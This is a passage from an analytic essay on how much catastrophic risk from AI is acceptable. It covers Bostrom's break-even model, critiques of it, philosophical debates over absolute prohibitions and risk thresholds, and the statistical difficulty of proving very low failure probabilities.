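- 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction
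- 92% to avoid certain extinction after 100 years
- 25% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years

The payments are less extreme than they sound. If consumption grows by 30% a year, people who give up 87.5% of it are back at today's level after about seven years. The figures measure the value of removing the risk and do not show that any amount of money could remove it. Still, a planner who would accept a 45% risk if there were no alternative would pay an enormous amount to remove a 10% risk. Showing that p is below the break-even point therefore does not justify leaving it there. ALARP is based on the same idea.

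### Adding the people who would come later

Bostrom counts only people alive today. To include later generations, let B be the average remaining life with AI, and let F be the value of all future people, expressed as additional years per living person. If those people would exist with or without AI, and would live equally good lives in either case, the break-even rule becomes

$$p < 1 - \frac{40 + F}{B + F} = \frac{B - 40}{B + F}$$

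Kent's estimate of 10¹⁷ future lives is about ten million for each person alive now, or a billion years at 100 years per life. The table multiplies that billion by the weight given to a year of a future person's life relative to a year for someone alive today.

| Remaining life with AI | No weight on future people | Weight of 1 in a million | Weight of 1 in 10,000 | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
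| 44 years | 9% | 0.4% | 0.004% | 4 in a billion |
| 60 years | 33% | 1.9% | 0.02% | 2 in 100 million |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 57% | 1.3% | 1.4 in a million |
| 10,000 years | 99.6% | 91% | 9% | 1 in 100,000 |

A person who values a future year at a ten-thousandth of a present one accepts about a 1% risk of catastrophe in a case where Bostrom's simple rule allows 97%. The difference between 1,400 and 10,000 years hardly affects the acceptable risk if only people alive today count, but it matters a great deal once the future has some weight.

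The table would be too strict if AI also protected later generations from other dangers. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of extinction by 2100, with about ten percentage points from AI. If a safe superintelligence removed the remaining risk of nearly 7%, someone who cared only about human survival this century could accept a risk of up to about 7% from launching it.

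The option to wait also lowers this limit. In Bostrom's model, an individual has a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of delay, but humanity risks only extinction from other causes, which is about 0.1% a year on Ord's estimate. If safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, a planner who wants humanity to survive should launch only when that risk is below about 0.9%, while an individual who wants to live for centuries would launch at 19%.

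### Objections to counting expected lifespans

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations after years of arguing for their importance. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the perspective that includes them for later work. Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom tell critics that his conclusions are only the results of a calculation, not his recommendations. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the restricted view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complex ethics, and thinks that part is worth examining separately.

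Haggstrom also objects that the models measure people's wellbeing and mostly ignore what people want. People may care about their descendants or humanity's survival for reasons unrelated to how long they themselves live. Bostrom does consider concern for others, noting that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He expects the two to roughly cancel, but this argument covers only relatives who are alive now. Haggstrom predicts that ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, but cites no survey on the question.

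Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people, while the other 3% went on to live for 1,400 years. The average remaining life would rise from 40 to 42 years, so the break-even rule permits the launch, though most people would call it mass murder. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should consider a 97% chance of killing everyone to be worse, because the 3% who survive the first launch, about 240 million people, could have descendants.

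Bostrom replied online that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. This distinction is a better defence for a government that declines to ban AI than for a company that launches a system it believes could kill everyone. Bostrom also pointed out that killing part of the population for certain would leave people with very unequal lives, but few people would consider equal treatment a point in favour of extinction.

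The objection also applies to the timing models. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, with no discounting, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. Average lifespan would be the same if, instead of everyone facing that gamble together, 32% of the population were certain to die. Someone who would refuse to kill those people to benefit the rest therefore needs a reason other than life expectancy to accept the gamble.

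### Delay as a third option

If the world in the same example waited 50 years, the risk at launch would fall from 32% to about 4%. But the average remaining life of people alive today would fall from 774 years to 414, because about 71% of them would die before the launch. The earlier date is better under Bostrom's model, but people who also value humanity's survival could reasonably prefer to wait.

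Medical progress without superintelligence would reduce what people lose by waiting for it. Bostrom suggests that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay might then be best even for people alive now. He treats such a breakthrough as a variation on his main model and does not estimate how likely it is. If developers could use weaker AI to speed up research on ageing, people could gain many more years of life without superintelligence.

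Bostrom replies that a real pause may differ from the one in the models. Research could move to less careful developers or to the military, and hardware could keep improving, so that capabilities jump when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He is less worried about a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, although he estimates that any such lead is now only a few months. These side effects of a pause are possible but have not been measured, and a poorly managed launch could have its own. Bostrom accepts that the analysis does not "on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

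### Consent

Surgery normally requires the patient's consent, but Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, and Haggstrom considers this a serious omission. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, made a similar charge when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts, which said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported the warning and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. A Pentagon official dismissed the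 warning.

A 10% risk is acceptable under Bostrom's simple rule, and to Growiec and Prettner's planner when θ is 1. The planner rejects it when θ is 1.5, and so does anyone who gives a future year of life even a ten-thousandth of the weight of a present one and expects AI to extend life to 1,400 years. A company that accepts such a risk therefore settles these disagreements for everyone else. Growiec and Prettner add that the few people who make the decision may be unusually willing to take existential risks, or may feel forced to by competition.

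People's interests differ even if they agree about the odds. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. Under the break-even rule, someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, but a child with 70 years left should accept no more than 22%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. Jones likewise expects poorer people to accept more risk for higher living standards. Neither argument shows that these people have agreed to take that risk.

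A majority vote would not fully solve the problem, because a launch would also impose the risk on people who voted against it and children too young to vote. Not launching would have victims too, including terminally ill people who would gladly take the chance. But a company that held back would not have caused their illnesses, whereas launching superintelligence would impose a new danger on people who object.

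## Whether any level above zero is acceptable

Some people hold that nobody may risk thousands of lives for cheaper electricity, whatever the odds, so ε must be zero. Philosophers call a prohibition absolute if no amount of benefit can override it. Kant, for example, held that people must always keep their promises, however bad the consequences. Such a rule is easy to apply when an action's effects are known, but it is much less clear what the rule requires when an action only might break it.

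### Three rules for a risky action

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to extend an absolute prohibition to uncertain cases. Each corresponds to a choice of ε.

| Rule | Level | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid any action that might cause the harm | ε = 0 | Forbids almost everything |
| Forbid only actions that are certain to cause it | Anything short of 1 | Forbids almost nothing |
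| Forbid actions whose risk exceeds a threshold | A fixed ε between 0 and 1 | Can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both |

Zero tolerance for broken promises would forbid nearly every action, because almost anything people do might break a promise they have forgotten. Likewise, a criminal court that had to be certain of guilt could never convict anyone. If a prohibition instead covers only actions that are certain to cause harm, it has no practical effect, because almost nothing is certain. It would allow, for example, a grid agent with a 99% chance of causing a months-long blackout.

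The last objection matters most for ε, because a chance constraint is a threshold rule. Huemer avoids all three objections by giving up absolute prohibitions. If a harm that is sure to happen has a large but finite weight W, a probability p of that harm has weight p × W, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Defenders of absolute prohibitions refuse to weigh such a harm against benefits, so several of them have tried to rescue one of the other rules.

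### Why ε = 0 leaves nothing to choose

Let the lowest risk that any policy can achieve be

$$p_{\min} = \min_{\pi}\, P_{\pi}(\text{violation within } T)$$

If the lowest violation probability any policy can achieve, p_min, is above zero, no policy satisfies the constraint at ε = 0, and the agent's optimisation problem has no solution. For an agent that judges policies by its own estimates, p_min will usually be above zero, because the agent has good reason to give every outcome some probability. Under Bayes' rule, a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the agent later observes.

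Zero tolerance forbids turning the grid agent off as well as running it, because shutdown also carries risk. Human operators would take over, and in the earlier invented example they had a 10-in-10,000 chance per year of a months-long blackout. The handover could also go wrong.

Expressing the prohibition as an infinite penalty has the opposite problem, because it can permit too much when every option carries some risk. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that would each cure a patient but have a 20%, a 1% and a 1-in-100-million chance, respectively, of killing the patient instead. An infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so all three drugs have the same expected value, and a rule that maximizes expected value permits any of them.

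A more sensible version ranks the two aims. The agent first minimises the probability of the violation, and considers performance only to break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Under this rule, the doctor has to choose the safest drug. But exact ties almost never happen, so the grid agent would accept any increase in the price of electricity to cut its risk from 1.00 to 0.99 in a billion. In Smith's example, nobody could drive to a pharmacy for headache pills, however many headaches they would relieve, because the drive might kill somebody.

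This ranking also allows a positive risk. Its effective limit is p_min, which depends on what available technology can achieve and could be 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion.

### Three ways to keep the zero

Regulators could require that the agent add no risk to a baseline, such as the risk under human operators. At least one option meets this rule, because leaving the grid with those operators adds no risk. If the rule applies to every risk the agent adds, it forbids nearly everything else, since almost any change creates some new way to fail even if it removes larger dangers. If the rule applies only to the net change, the agent may run the grid at up to the baseline risk of 10 in 10,000 per year. That is a positive ε, which the regulator has taken from past practice without asking whether it was acceptable.

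Engineers could instead require zero risk only within a model, by listing the conditions they consider relevant and designing an agent that never causes the violation under any of them. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) defends a philosophical version of this approach. In one example, an official who gives pedestrians' lives lexical priority over passengers' convenience is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. With the higher limit, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, which would cause 1,000 units of harm. With the present limit, the chance is 45%, but the harm would be only 2 units. The expected harm is 1 unit with the higher limit and 0.9 with the present one, so the official should keep the present limit.

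Lee-Stronach then lets the official ignore any possibility that is much less likely than the most likely alternative, for instance by odds of more than 99 to 1. This removes the 0.1% chance, so within the model the higher limit carries no risk to pedestrians, and the official can raise the limit for the passengers' convenience. However, the ignored possibility had more expected harm than everything that could go wrong under the present limit. Lee-Stronach says the cut-off should depend on the stakes, and should be the one that gives the best expected results when people follow it as a rule. For a catastrophe, that would presumably make the cut-off very small, but somebody would still have to choose a cut-off above zero, and the model's finding of zero risk depends on that choice.

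Smith also argues that new evidence may make a negligible possibility significant, but a model that omits the possibility cannot represent this change. For example, if engineers leave out the chance that all transformers share a defect, a report of such defects cannot make the agent more cautious until somebody rebuilds the model.

The third repair forbids kinds of action instead of outcomes. Engineers can give the grid agent software with no command for switching off the transformers' protective equipment. If the software works as designed, the probability that the agent issues such a command is zero. But the agent could still destroy the transformers through a series of commands that each look harmless. It also could not issue the forbidden command in the rare case where it would prevent a blackout. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, treats this inflexibility as typical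 of moral constraints, which forbid one violation even when it would prevent several others.

Rules for people often forbid acting with a harmful intention. Under the doctrine of double effect, a pilot may never aim to kill civilians but may attack a military target while foreseeing that some civilians will die. Huemer argues that zero tolerance is unworkable even here, although people seem to know their own intentions. In his example, a pilot bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot says that the plan did not depend on the residents being innocent, since killing soldiers would have frightened the enemy just as well. To condemn this pilot, the doctrine has to forbid attacks on people who are probably innocent, and then it must specify how probable their innocence has to be. A rule against exact software commands avoids this problem, but an agent may be unsure whether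 an action counts as "deceiving operators" or "attacking infrastructure".

### Two risks that are acceptable only separately

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006) posed the best-known problem for thresholds. In Tarsney's retelling, two skiers are coming down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can stop each skier only by shooting. Under your moral theory, you should kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims, but you are absolutely forbidden to kill someone who endangers them by accident. You do not know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

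Suppose you may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is at most 10%, and each of two skiers has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The rule permits shooting each skier considered separately, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%.

The same thing happens with AI deployments. Suppose the limit ε is 1 in 10,000 per year, and two regions each want an agent with a 0.8 in 10,000 annual risk of causing a months-long blackout. Each agent meets the limit whether or not the other region goes ahead. But the chance that at least one region has a blackout is about 1.6 in 10,000, so a regulator who treats the two as one decision must refuse. Two companies supplying one agent each would therefore pass, while one company supplying both would fail, although the danger to residents is the same.

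This breaks a principle that Huemer states: if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases where one act changes what the other will do. For example, a bomb disposal expert may be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but set it off by cutting both. The two grid agents do not affect each other in this way.

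One solution is to limit the total risk with a risk budget. The second region then has to wait or install a safer agent. Huemer finds such a limit absurd in criminal justice. Suppose the total limit is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 100,000. After a million convictions close to that standard, the courts will almost certainly have punished an innocent person, so the budget forbids even this cautious system. A jury that had already convicted one doubtful defendant might also need stronger evidence to convict the next.

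This objection is weaker for catastrophes. Limiting the chance of any mistake seems unreasonable for a court system because it can make some mistakes and still be worth having. But people who want to avoid an event that would end their society care about exactly the chance that it ever happens. An earlier project would also reduce what a later one may do, but government caps on total pollution already work this way.

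Patrick Hawley, another philosopher who replied to the skier case, proposed first eliminating every combination of actions that exceeds the limit and then choosing the best of the rest. A chance constraint on a whole policy works the same way. Lee-Stronach objects that this sometimes leaves no options. Suppose a doctor must treat 30 patients, each of whom has a 90% chance of responding to drug A and a 10% chance of responding to drug B, and the wrong drug does harm. Even if everyone gets drug A, the chance of harming nobody is only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A 95% limit on the risk of harming somebody therefore eliminates every option, though the doctor should obviously use drug A. A regulator who sets ε below p_min faces the same problem and needs a fallback rule, such as choosing the policy with the lowest risk.

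### Limits that protect individuals

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson in 2008 that the constraint protects individuals. As Lee-Stronach describes their view, only individuals have rights, and the two skiers do not form a group with a right of its own. Each skier can object to an 8% chance of being shot while innocent, but nobody bears the combined 15% chance, so nobody can object to it. On this view, you may therefore shoot both.

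This approach works for the two grid agents because nobody lives in both regions. Dutch and British limits on individual risk follow similar reasoning. But the approach doesn't limit the number of regions, so a thousand agents could each stay within ε and together still make a blackout likely in at least one region.

Limits on each person's risk can also produce terrible choices. In a case from Huemer, a soldier can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. The soldier can instead let a computer destroy one of ten enemy cities at random, which is certain to kill a million innocent people. A rule that nobody may face more than a 10% risk of being killed while innocent forbids the shooting but permits the destruction of a city, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

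The reply fails when each act endangers everyone. Suppose two companies each run a system with a 0.8-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth. Every individual then bears both risks, about 1.6 in 10,000 in total, and can object to the pair even though neither system exceeds the limit alone, so the paradox returns. Lee-Stronach makes the same point on a smaller scale with one patient who needs three treatments, each of which is safe enough on its own but which together exceed the limit.

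Under this approach, a single system that could kill everyone is also no worse than one that could kill one person with the same probability. Anyone who adopts the approach needs a separate reason to care about the number of deaths.

### A threshold of one half

Critics also say that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive one from stochastic dominance. One action stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one.

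Suppose you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon. Suppose also that keeping a promise is better than any ordinary benefit and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss.

| | You made the promise (probability q) | You did not (probability 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Help paint | Better than any ordinary benefit | +5 |
| Go to the game | Worse than any ordinary loss | +20 |

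Going to the game has a 1 − q chance of giving you at least +20, and helping has a q chance. Once q reaches 50%, helping is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of value, so it dominates, and no reasonable attitude to risk could justify going to the game. If there is also a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and you will have a miserable time, the threshold falls to 40%.

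A 50% threshold is far too high for a catastrophe. Tarsney accepts that it seems too lax for serious wrongs, such as punishing the innocent, and offers it as a minimum to which people can add stricter rules. The threshold also depends on treating compliance as better than any ordinary benefit. If declining to launch a dangerous system is merely neutral, declining dominates launching only when the catastrophe is certain, which is Huemer's maximal tolerance again. Tarsney notes that the threshold is lower for more serious violations, and that it can fall arbitrarily close to zero when people are very unsure about the value of their options for other reasons. That fits catastrophes better, but the threshold would then depend on how unsure the decision maker is.

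To deal with the skiers, Tarsney proposes "Minimalism", under which people judge each choice separately and may combine choices that are each permissible. You may then shoot both skiers, but you may use a single bullet for both only if you could also have shot each one separately. If a single bullet for both is your only option, you face one choice with a 15% risk, which the rule forbids. Tarsney calls this result "extremely counterintuitive" but thinks the alternatives are worse.

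To show why, Tarsney starts with someone who runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If that is permissible, a thousand people may each do the same with different victims, although an innocent person will then almost certainly die. One person may also take the risk a thousand times, press a thousand buttons at once, or press a single button with the same effect. These small steps lead to the conclusion that someone may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000. Anyone who accepts the first case but rejects the last has to reject a step in between. Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step from many choices made with one button to a single choice with the same results.

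If every act endangers the same people, however, there is a much better step at which to reject the argument. Suppose that one person may run a 1% risk of killing everyone, perhaps to prevent a worse danger. It doesn't follow that a thousand people may each do so, because humanity would almost certainly not survive. Tarsney sees no reasonable way to reject this step in the original argument, but there each act endangers a different group, and most of the groups survive. Minimalism is also dangerous as a rule for risks to the same people, because it would permit each act regardless of the total risk.

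### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Lee-Stronach's rule for moral priorities handles risks to everyone better than either of these replies. It requires decision makers to say in advance which risks count together. When particular groups bear particular risks, fairness may be a reason to consider each group separately. When a danger falls on the whole population equally, as in a nuclear disaster, an official may care only about whether it happens. The risks from two systems that could each kill everyone are then added together, which removes the conflict between the two answers. But the rule covers only decisions made at one time, so a regulator who approves systems year after year still has to decide whether past risks count.

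Lee-Stronach proves a more general result in a later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*. Suppose a rule judges whether an action is permissible by its risk alone, regardless of the alternatives. If the rule permits some risks and forbids others that fall short of certainty, it can give different answers for morally equivalent actions, depending on whether they are described singly or as a series. It can also treat a more dangerous option and a less dangerous one alike, even when someone has to choose between them. A plain chance constraint has this second defect whenever every option's risk exceeds ε.

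Rules that compare options can avoid both problems. One is the lexical ranking, which makes extreme demands. Another counts benefits but caps their combined value below the disvalue of the harm. Benefits might then justify a small risk of catastrophe but could never justify the certainty of one. If the cap is a thousandth of the harm's disvalue, the benefits can never justify a risk above 1 in 1,000. The cap resembles the limit on utility in some of the economic models of AI, and its ratio to the harm's disvalue is as hard to choose as ε.

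### Jonas and the stakes of refusal

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas defended zero tolerance for risks to the existence of humanity as a whole. He accepted that an individual may risk their own life, and that a statesman may sometimes risk a great deal to save a country. But he argued that humanity has a duty to go on existing, and that no generation has the right to gamble with that for everyone who would come later. Jonas therefore wanted decision makers to treat even a doubtful possibility of such a disaster as if it were certain, much as Taleb and colleagues later recommended for ruin.

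He also distinguished between taking great risks to prevent the worst evils and taking them to make life better. He thought progress cannot justify risking everything, because people can live without further progress. This would rule out Bostrom's gamble on much longer lives and Jones's on faster growth.

One objection to Jonas's rule is that refusing a technology can also put humanity's existence at risk. Toby Ord's 2020 estimates imply a risk of nearly 7% that something other than AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Existential catastrophes include unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, but suppose for simplicity that the whole 7% were a risk of extinction. Suppose also that a superintelligence had a 3% chance of killing everyone but would otherwise cut the 7% to 1%. Launching it would leave a total risk of about 4%, so banning it would be more dangerous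 than launching it. If Jonas's rule covers both options, it forbids both and gives no guidance.

Jonas could answer that people gamble with humanity's existence only through their actions, so the threat from an asteroid is not a gamble. This keeps the rule consistent, but it could require a government to refuse the one technology that would deflect the asteroid. His distinction between saving and improving suggests a better answer. A risk of extinction would be acceptable only if taking it reduced the total risk of extinction, never in return for wealth or convenience. This rule would give survival lexical priority over other goods. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* takes a related approach to environmental catastrophes and gives precaution a mathematical form, which the philosopher Daniel Steel had apparently considered impossible and unnecessary.

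Under this reading, if the risk of not launching is 7%, a launch with a 4% risk passes the test and one with an 8% risk fails, whatever other benefits it offers. The comparison also has to include waiting. At 7% per century, a ten-year delay would carry a risk of only about 0.7%, and safety research might reduce the 3% risk of the launch by more than that. A developer who argues that refusing to launch is also a gamble therefore has to show that launching now is safer than launching later. Nobody can estimate any of these figures well, and under a strict ranking, a tiny difference between two poor estimates would determine whether the launch passes.

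### Risks small enough to ignore

A de minimis rule allows decision makers to ignore harms whose probability falls below a threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this strategy "discounting" and notes that it lets absolute moral theories give guidance under risk. An official could then keep zero tolerance for risks above the threshold and ignore the rest.

Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, motivates such rules with the example of a trip to buy groceries. The road to one shop passes some diplomatic buildings, so going there carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and causing a nuclear war. Even a minute probability, multiplied by the disvalue of nuclear war, could outweigh the prices, the distance and everything else that ought to decide where to shop.

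Smith would not draw the line by probability. The shopper may ignore a possibility if it is highly abnormal, which means that, given the evidence, it would call for much more explanation than its absence would. Improbable events are not always abnormal in this sense. Any particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but a win by that ticket needs no special explanation. The expected utility of an action A then counts only the states S that are normal enough:

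$$\sum_{S} P(S \mid \text{no highly abnormal state occurs})\; u(A, S)$$

Here u is the utility of taking action A in state S. Smith allows people to use either this formula or ordinary expected utility, so nobody has to ignore anything.

Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson have raised three objections, which Smith reports and answers. The first is that the rule can permit an option that is never better than another and is sometimes worse. If a free safeguard helps only in an ignorable state, the options with and without it have the same value under the rule, so a developer may leave it out. Smith suggests breaking such ties by ordinary expected utility, which favours the safeguard. But if the safeguard costs one dollar, the option without it has the higher value under the rule, and the developer may again leave it out.

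This leads to Lundgren and Stefánsson's second objection, that people should not ignore dangers they could easily remove. Their example is Lyme disease, which may have no early symptoms but is easy to treat. Smith replies that someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the disease when booking a holiday, but not after finding a bite. This reply is convincing for a holiday but less so for an operator who could prevent a months-long blackout for a few dollars.

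Their last objection is that nobody should ignore the most extreme harms, however small the risk. They point to radon, a radioactive gas that building materials usually release only in tiny amounts. Smith answers that a high level in untested materials would need no special explanation, so builders are not allowed to ignore it, though they might be if thorough tests had found nothing. Likewise, developers could not dismiss the possibility that an untested AI system will fail catastrophically just because they estimated a low probability. But Smith accepts that the rule will sometimes allow people to ignore extreme harms, and defends this with the grocery case, in which a shopper has no real evidence that the choice of road matters to world peace. The developer of a system that passed its tests, however, may know that such tests miss one dangerous system in a hundred. A rule that lets the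 developer ignore that possibility is far too permissive for an irreversible harm.

The normality rule has one clear advantage over a probability cut-off, which can give different answers depending on how you divide up the outcomes. Suppose you may ignore any outcome with a probability below 1 in 5 million, and you want to give a friend with a headache one pill from a pile of ten million, ten of which are poisoned. The chance of killing your friend is 1 in a million, so you may not ignore it. But if you treat each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so you may ignore all ten.

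People can divide a larger risk in the same way. For example, a yearly blackout risk of 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 88 million per hour. An operator who ignores any risk below 1 in a million could therefore ignore the risk in each of the year's 8,760 hours, and so ignore the entire yearly risk.

Smith's measure of abnormality, written ab, prevents this because it does not add up as probability does:

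$$ab(X \text{ or } Y) = \min\{ab(X),\, ab(Y)\}$$

An outcome that can happen in several ways is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal of those ways. If a blackout at some point in the year is normal enough to count, a blackout in at least one particular hour must be too, so the operator cannot make the risk ignorable in every period by dividing the year more finely. Drawing a poisoned pill needs no more explanation than drawing any other, so you may not ignore the risk even if only one pill in ten million is poisoned.

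People who prefer a probability cut-off can define the event first, then apply the cut-off to its total probability across all the ways it could happen. A chance constraint does this for each agent, but the risks that many developers each ignore would still add up.

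## Whether very small probabilities can be shown to hold

Suppose a regulator sets ε at one in a million per year for the grid agent, and the owners report that the agent meets it. They may be referring to the true probability p of a months-long blackout, but nobody can observe p. They can only use evidence to calculate an upper bound u on p, and there is some probability δ that the evidence is misleading and p is above u.

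The numbers p and u can differ greatly, and a stricter ε changes neither. An agent can have a p of 1 in a billion but a u of about 1 in 1,000 if its owners have hardly tested it. Another agent may have a u of 1 in a million but a p of 1 in 100 because the tests missed something.

### Counting trials without a failure

By the compounding formula, a system gets through n independent trials safely with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to δ:

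$$(1-u)^n = \delta, \qquad u \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 5% and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so n trials without a failure give an upper bound u of about 3/n on the failure probability. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra trials, because n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but halving u doubles n.

| Level to show with 95% confidence | Failure-free exposure needed | Time with 1,000 copies running |
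|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 30,000 years | 30 years |
| 1 in 1 million per year | 3 million years | 3,000 years |
| 1 in 1 billion per hour (aviation's limit for one failure condition) | 3 billion hours | about 340 years |

A δ of 5% is less alarming here than it may seem, because a system whose failure probability is far above the limit would almost certainly fail at least one trial. For any failure probability p, the chance that a system passes n trials and then fails the next one is at most about 0.37/n, but only if the next trial is like the earlier ones.

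Real operation cannot provide such evidence for an irreversible harm. If the agent's p is exactly one in a million per year, three million years of operation would have a 95% chance of causing at least one blackout. Nearly all the trials would therefore have to be run in a simulator.

### What software engineers concluded

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined a requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour missions. Waiting for a single failure would take 114 years with 10,000 copies on test, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

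Removing faults as tests reveal them is too slow to meet the requirement. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

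Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one receiving an input every hour needs about 32 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. A thousand computers could finish that in under two weeks. They warn, however, that slow systems usually need more computing time per input. A grid agent's decisions also depend on what happened in earlier hours, so single inputs would be poor trials.

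Could other evidence replace the missing trials? Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who has no prior opinion about a system's failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system survives another t hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the odds of another 1,000 are therefore even. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, must more or less believe before testing starts that the million hours will be free of failure.

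Until software has been in use for a long time, little evidence could justify a strong belief that its probability of failure is very small. If all ten previous projects using a development method met their targets, an observer with no prior opinion should still give the next project a 1-in-12 chance of missing its target. Separate teams can write several versions of a program that check one another, but the versions tend to fail together on difficult inputs. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Very reliable software does exist, including the software in American telephone switches, but engineers learned how reliable it was from long use.

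Computers have since become much faster. A later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), accepts that engineers can now simulate very extensive tests. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted.

### When the safety argument is flawed

The owners could instead calculate the risk of a blackout from physics and engineering. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

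$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

In one example, the argument that a catastrophe is unlikely has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes one in a million to the total probability of catastrophe, and no improvement in the calculation can bring the total below that.

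| Result of the calculation | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 2 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | just over 1 in 1 million |
| Zero | 1 in 1 million |

The chance that a risk estimate is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. In hospitals, where people have every reason to be careful, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. Even if every calculation is correct, a risk estimate can also be wrong because of its background theory or the model that applies the theory to the case.

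An estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it can be too low by far more. An error in an estimate of 40% could just as easily make it too high as too low.

The size of the floor depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking about the danger of black holes at CERN's collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in the argument is far larger than that. But if the argument failed, people would fall back on their earlier estimate of the risk from colliders, which might be far below 1 in 1,000. An AI agent that controls every switch in a region could cause a disaster in a much more obvious way. If the argument for its safety had a 1-in-100 chance of being flawed, and the risk given a flaw were 1 in 10, the floor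 would be 1 in 1,000.

A second, independent argument lowers the floor. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the floor in the original example drops to one in a billion. But independence is hard to get, for the same reason that separately written programs fail together. If a tenth of the flaws come from an assumption that both arguments share, the floor drops only to about one in 10 million.

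### A safety test for language models

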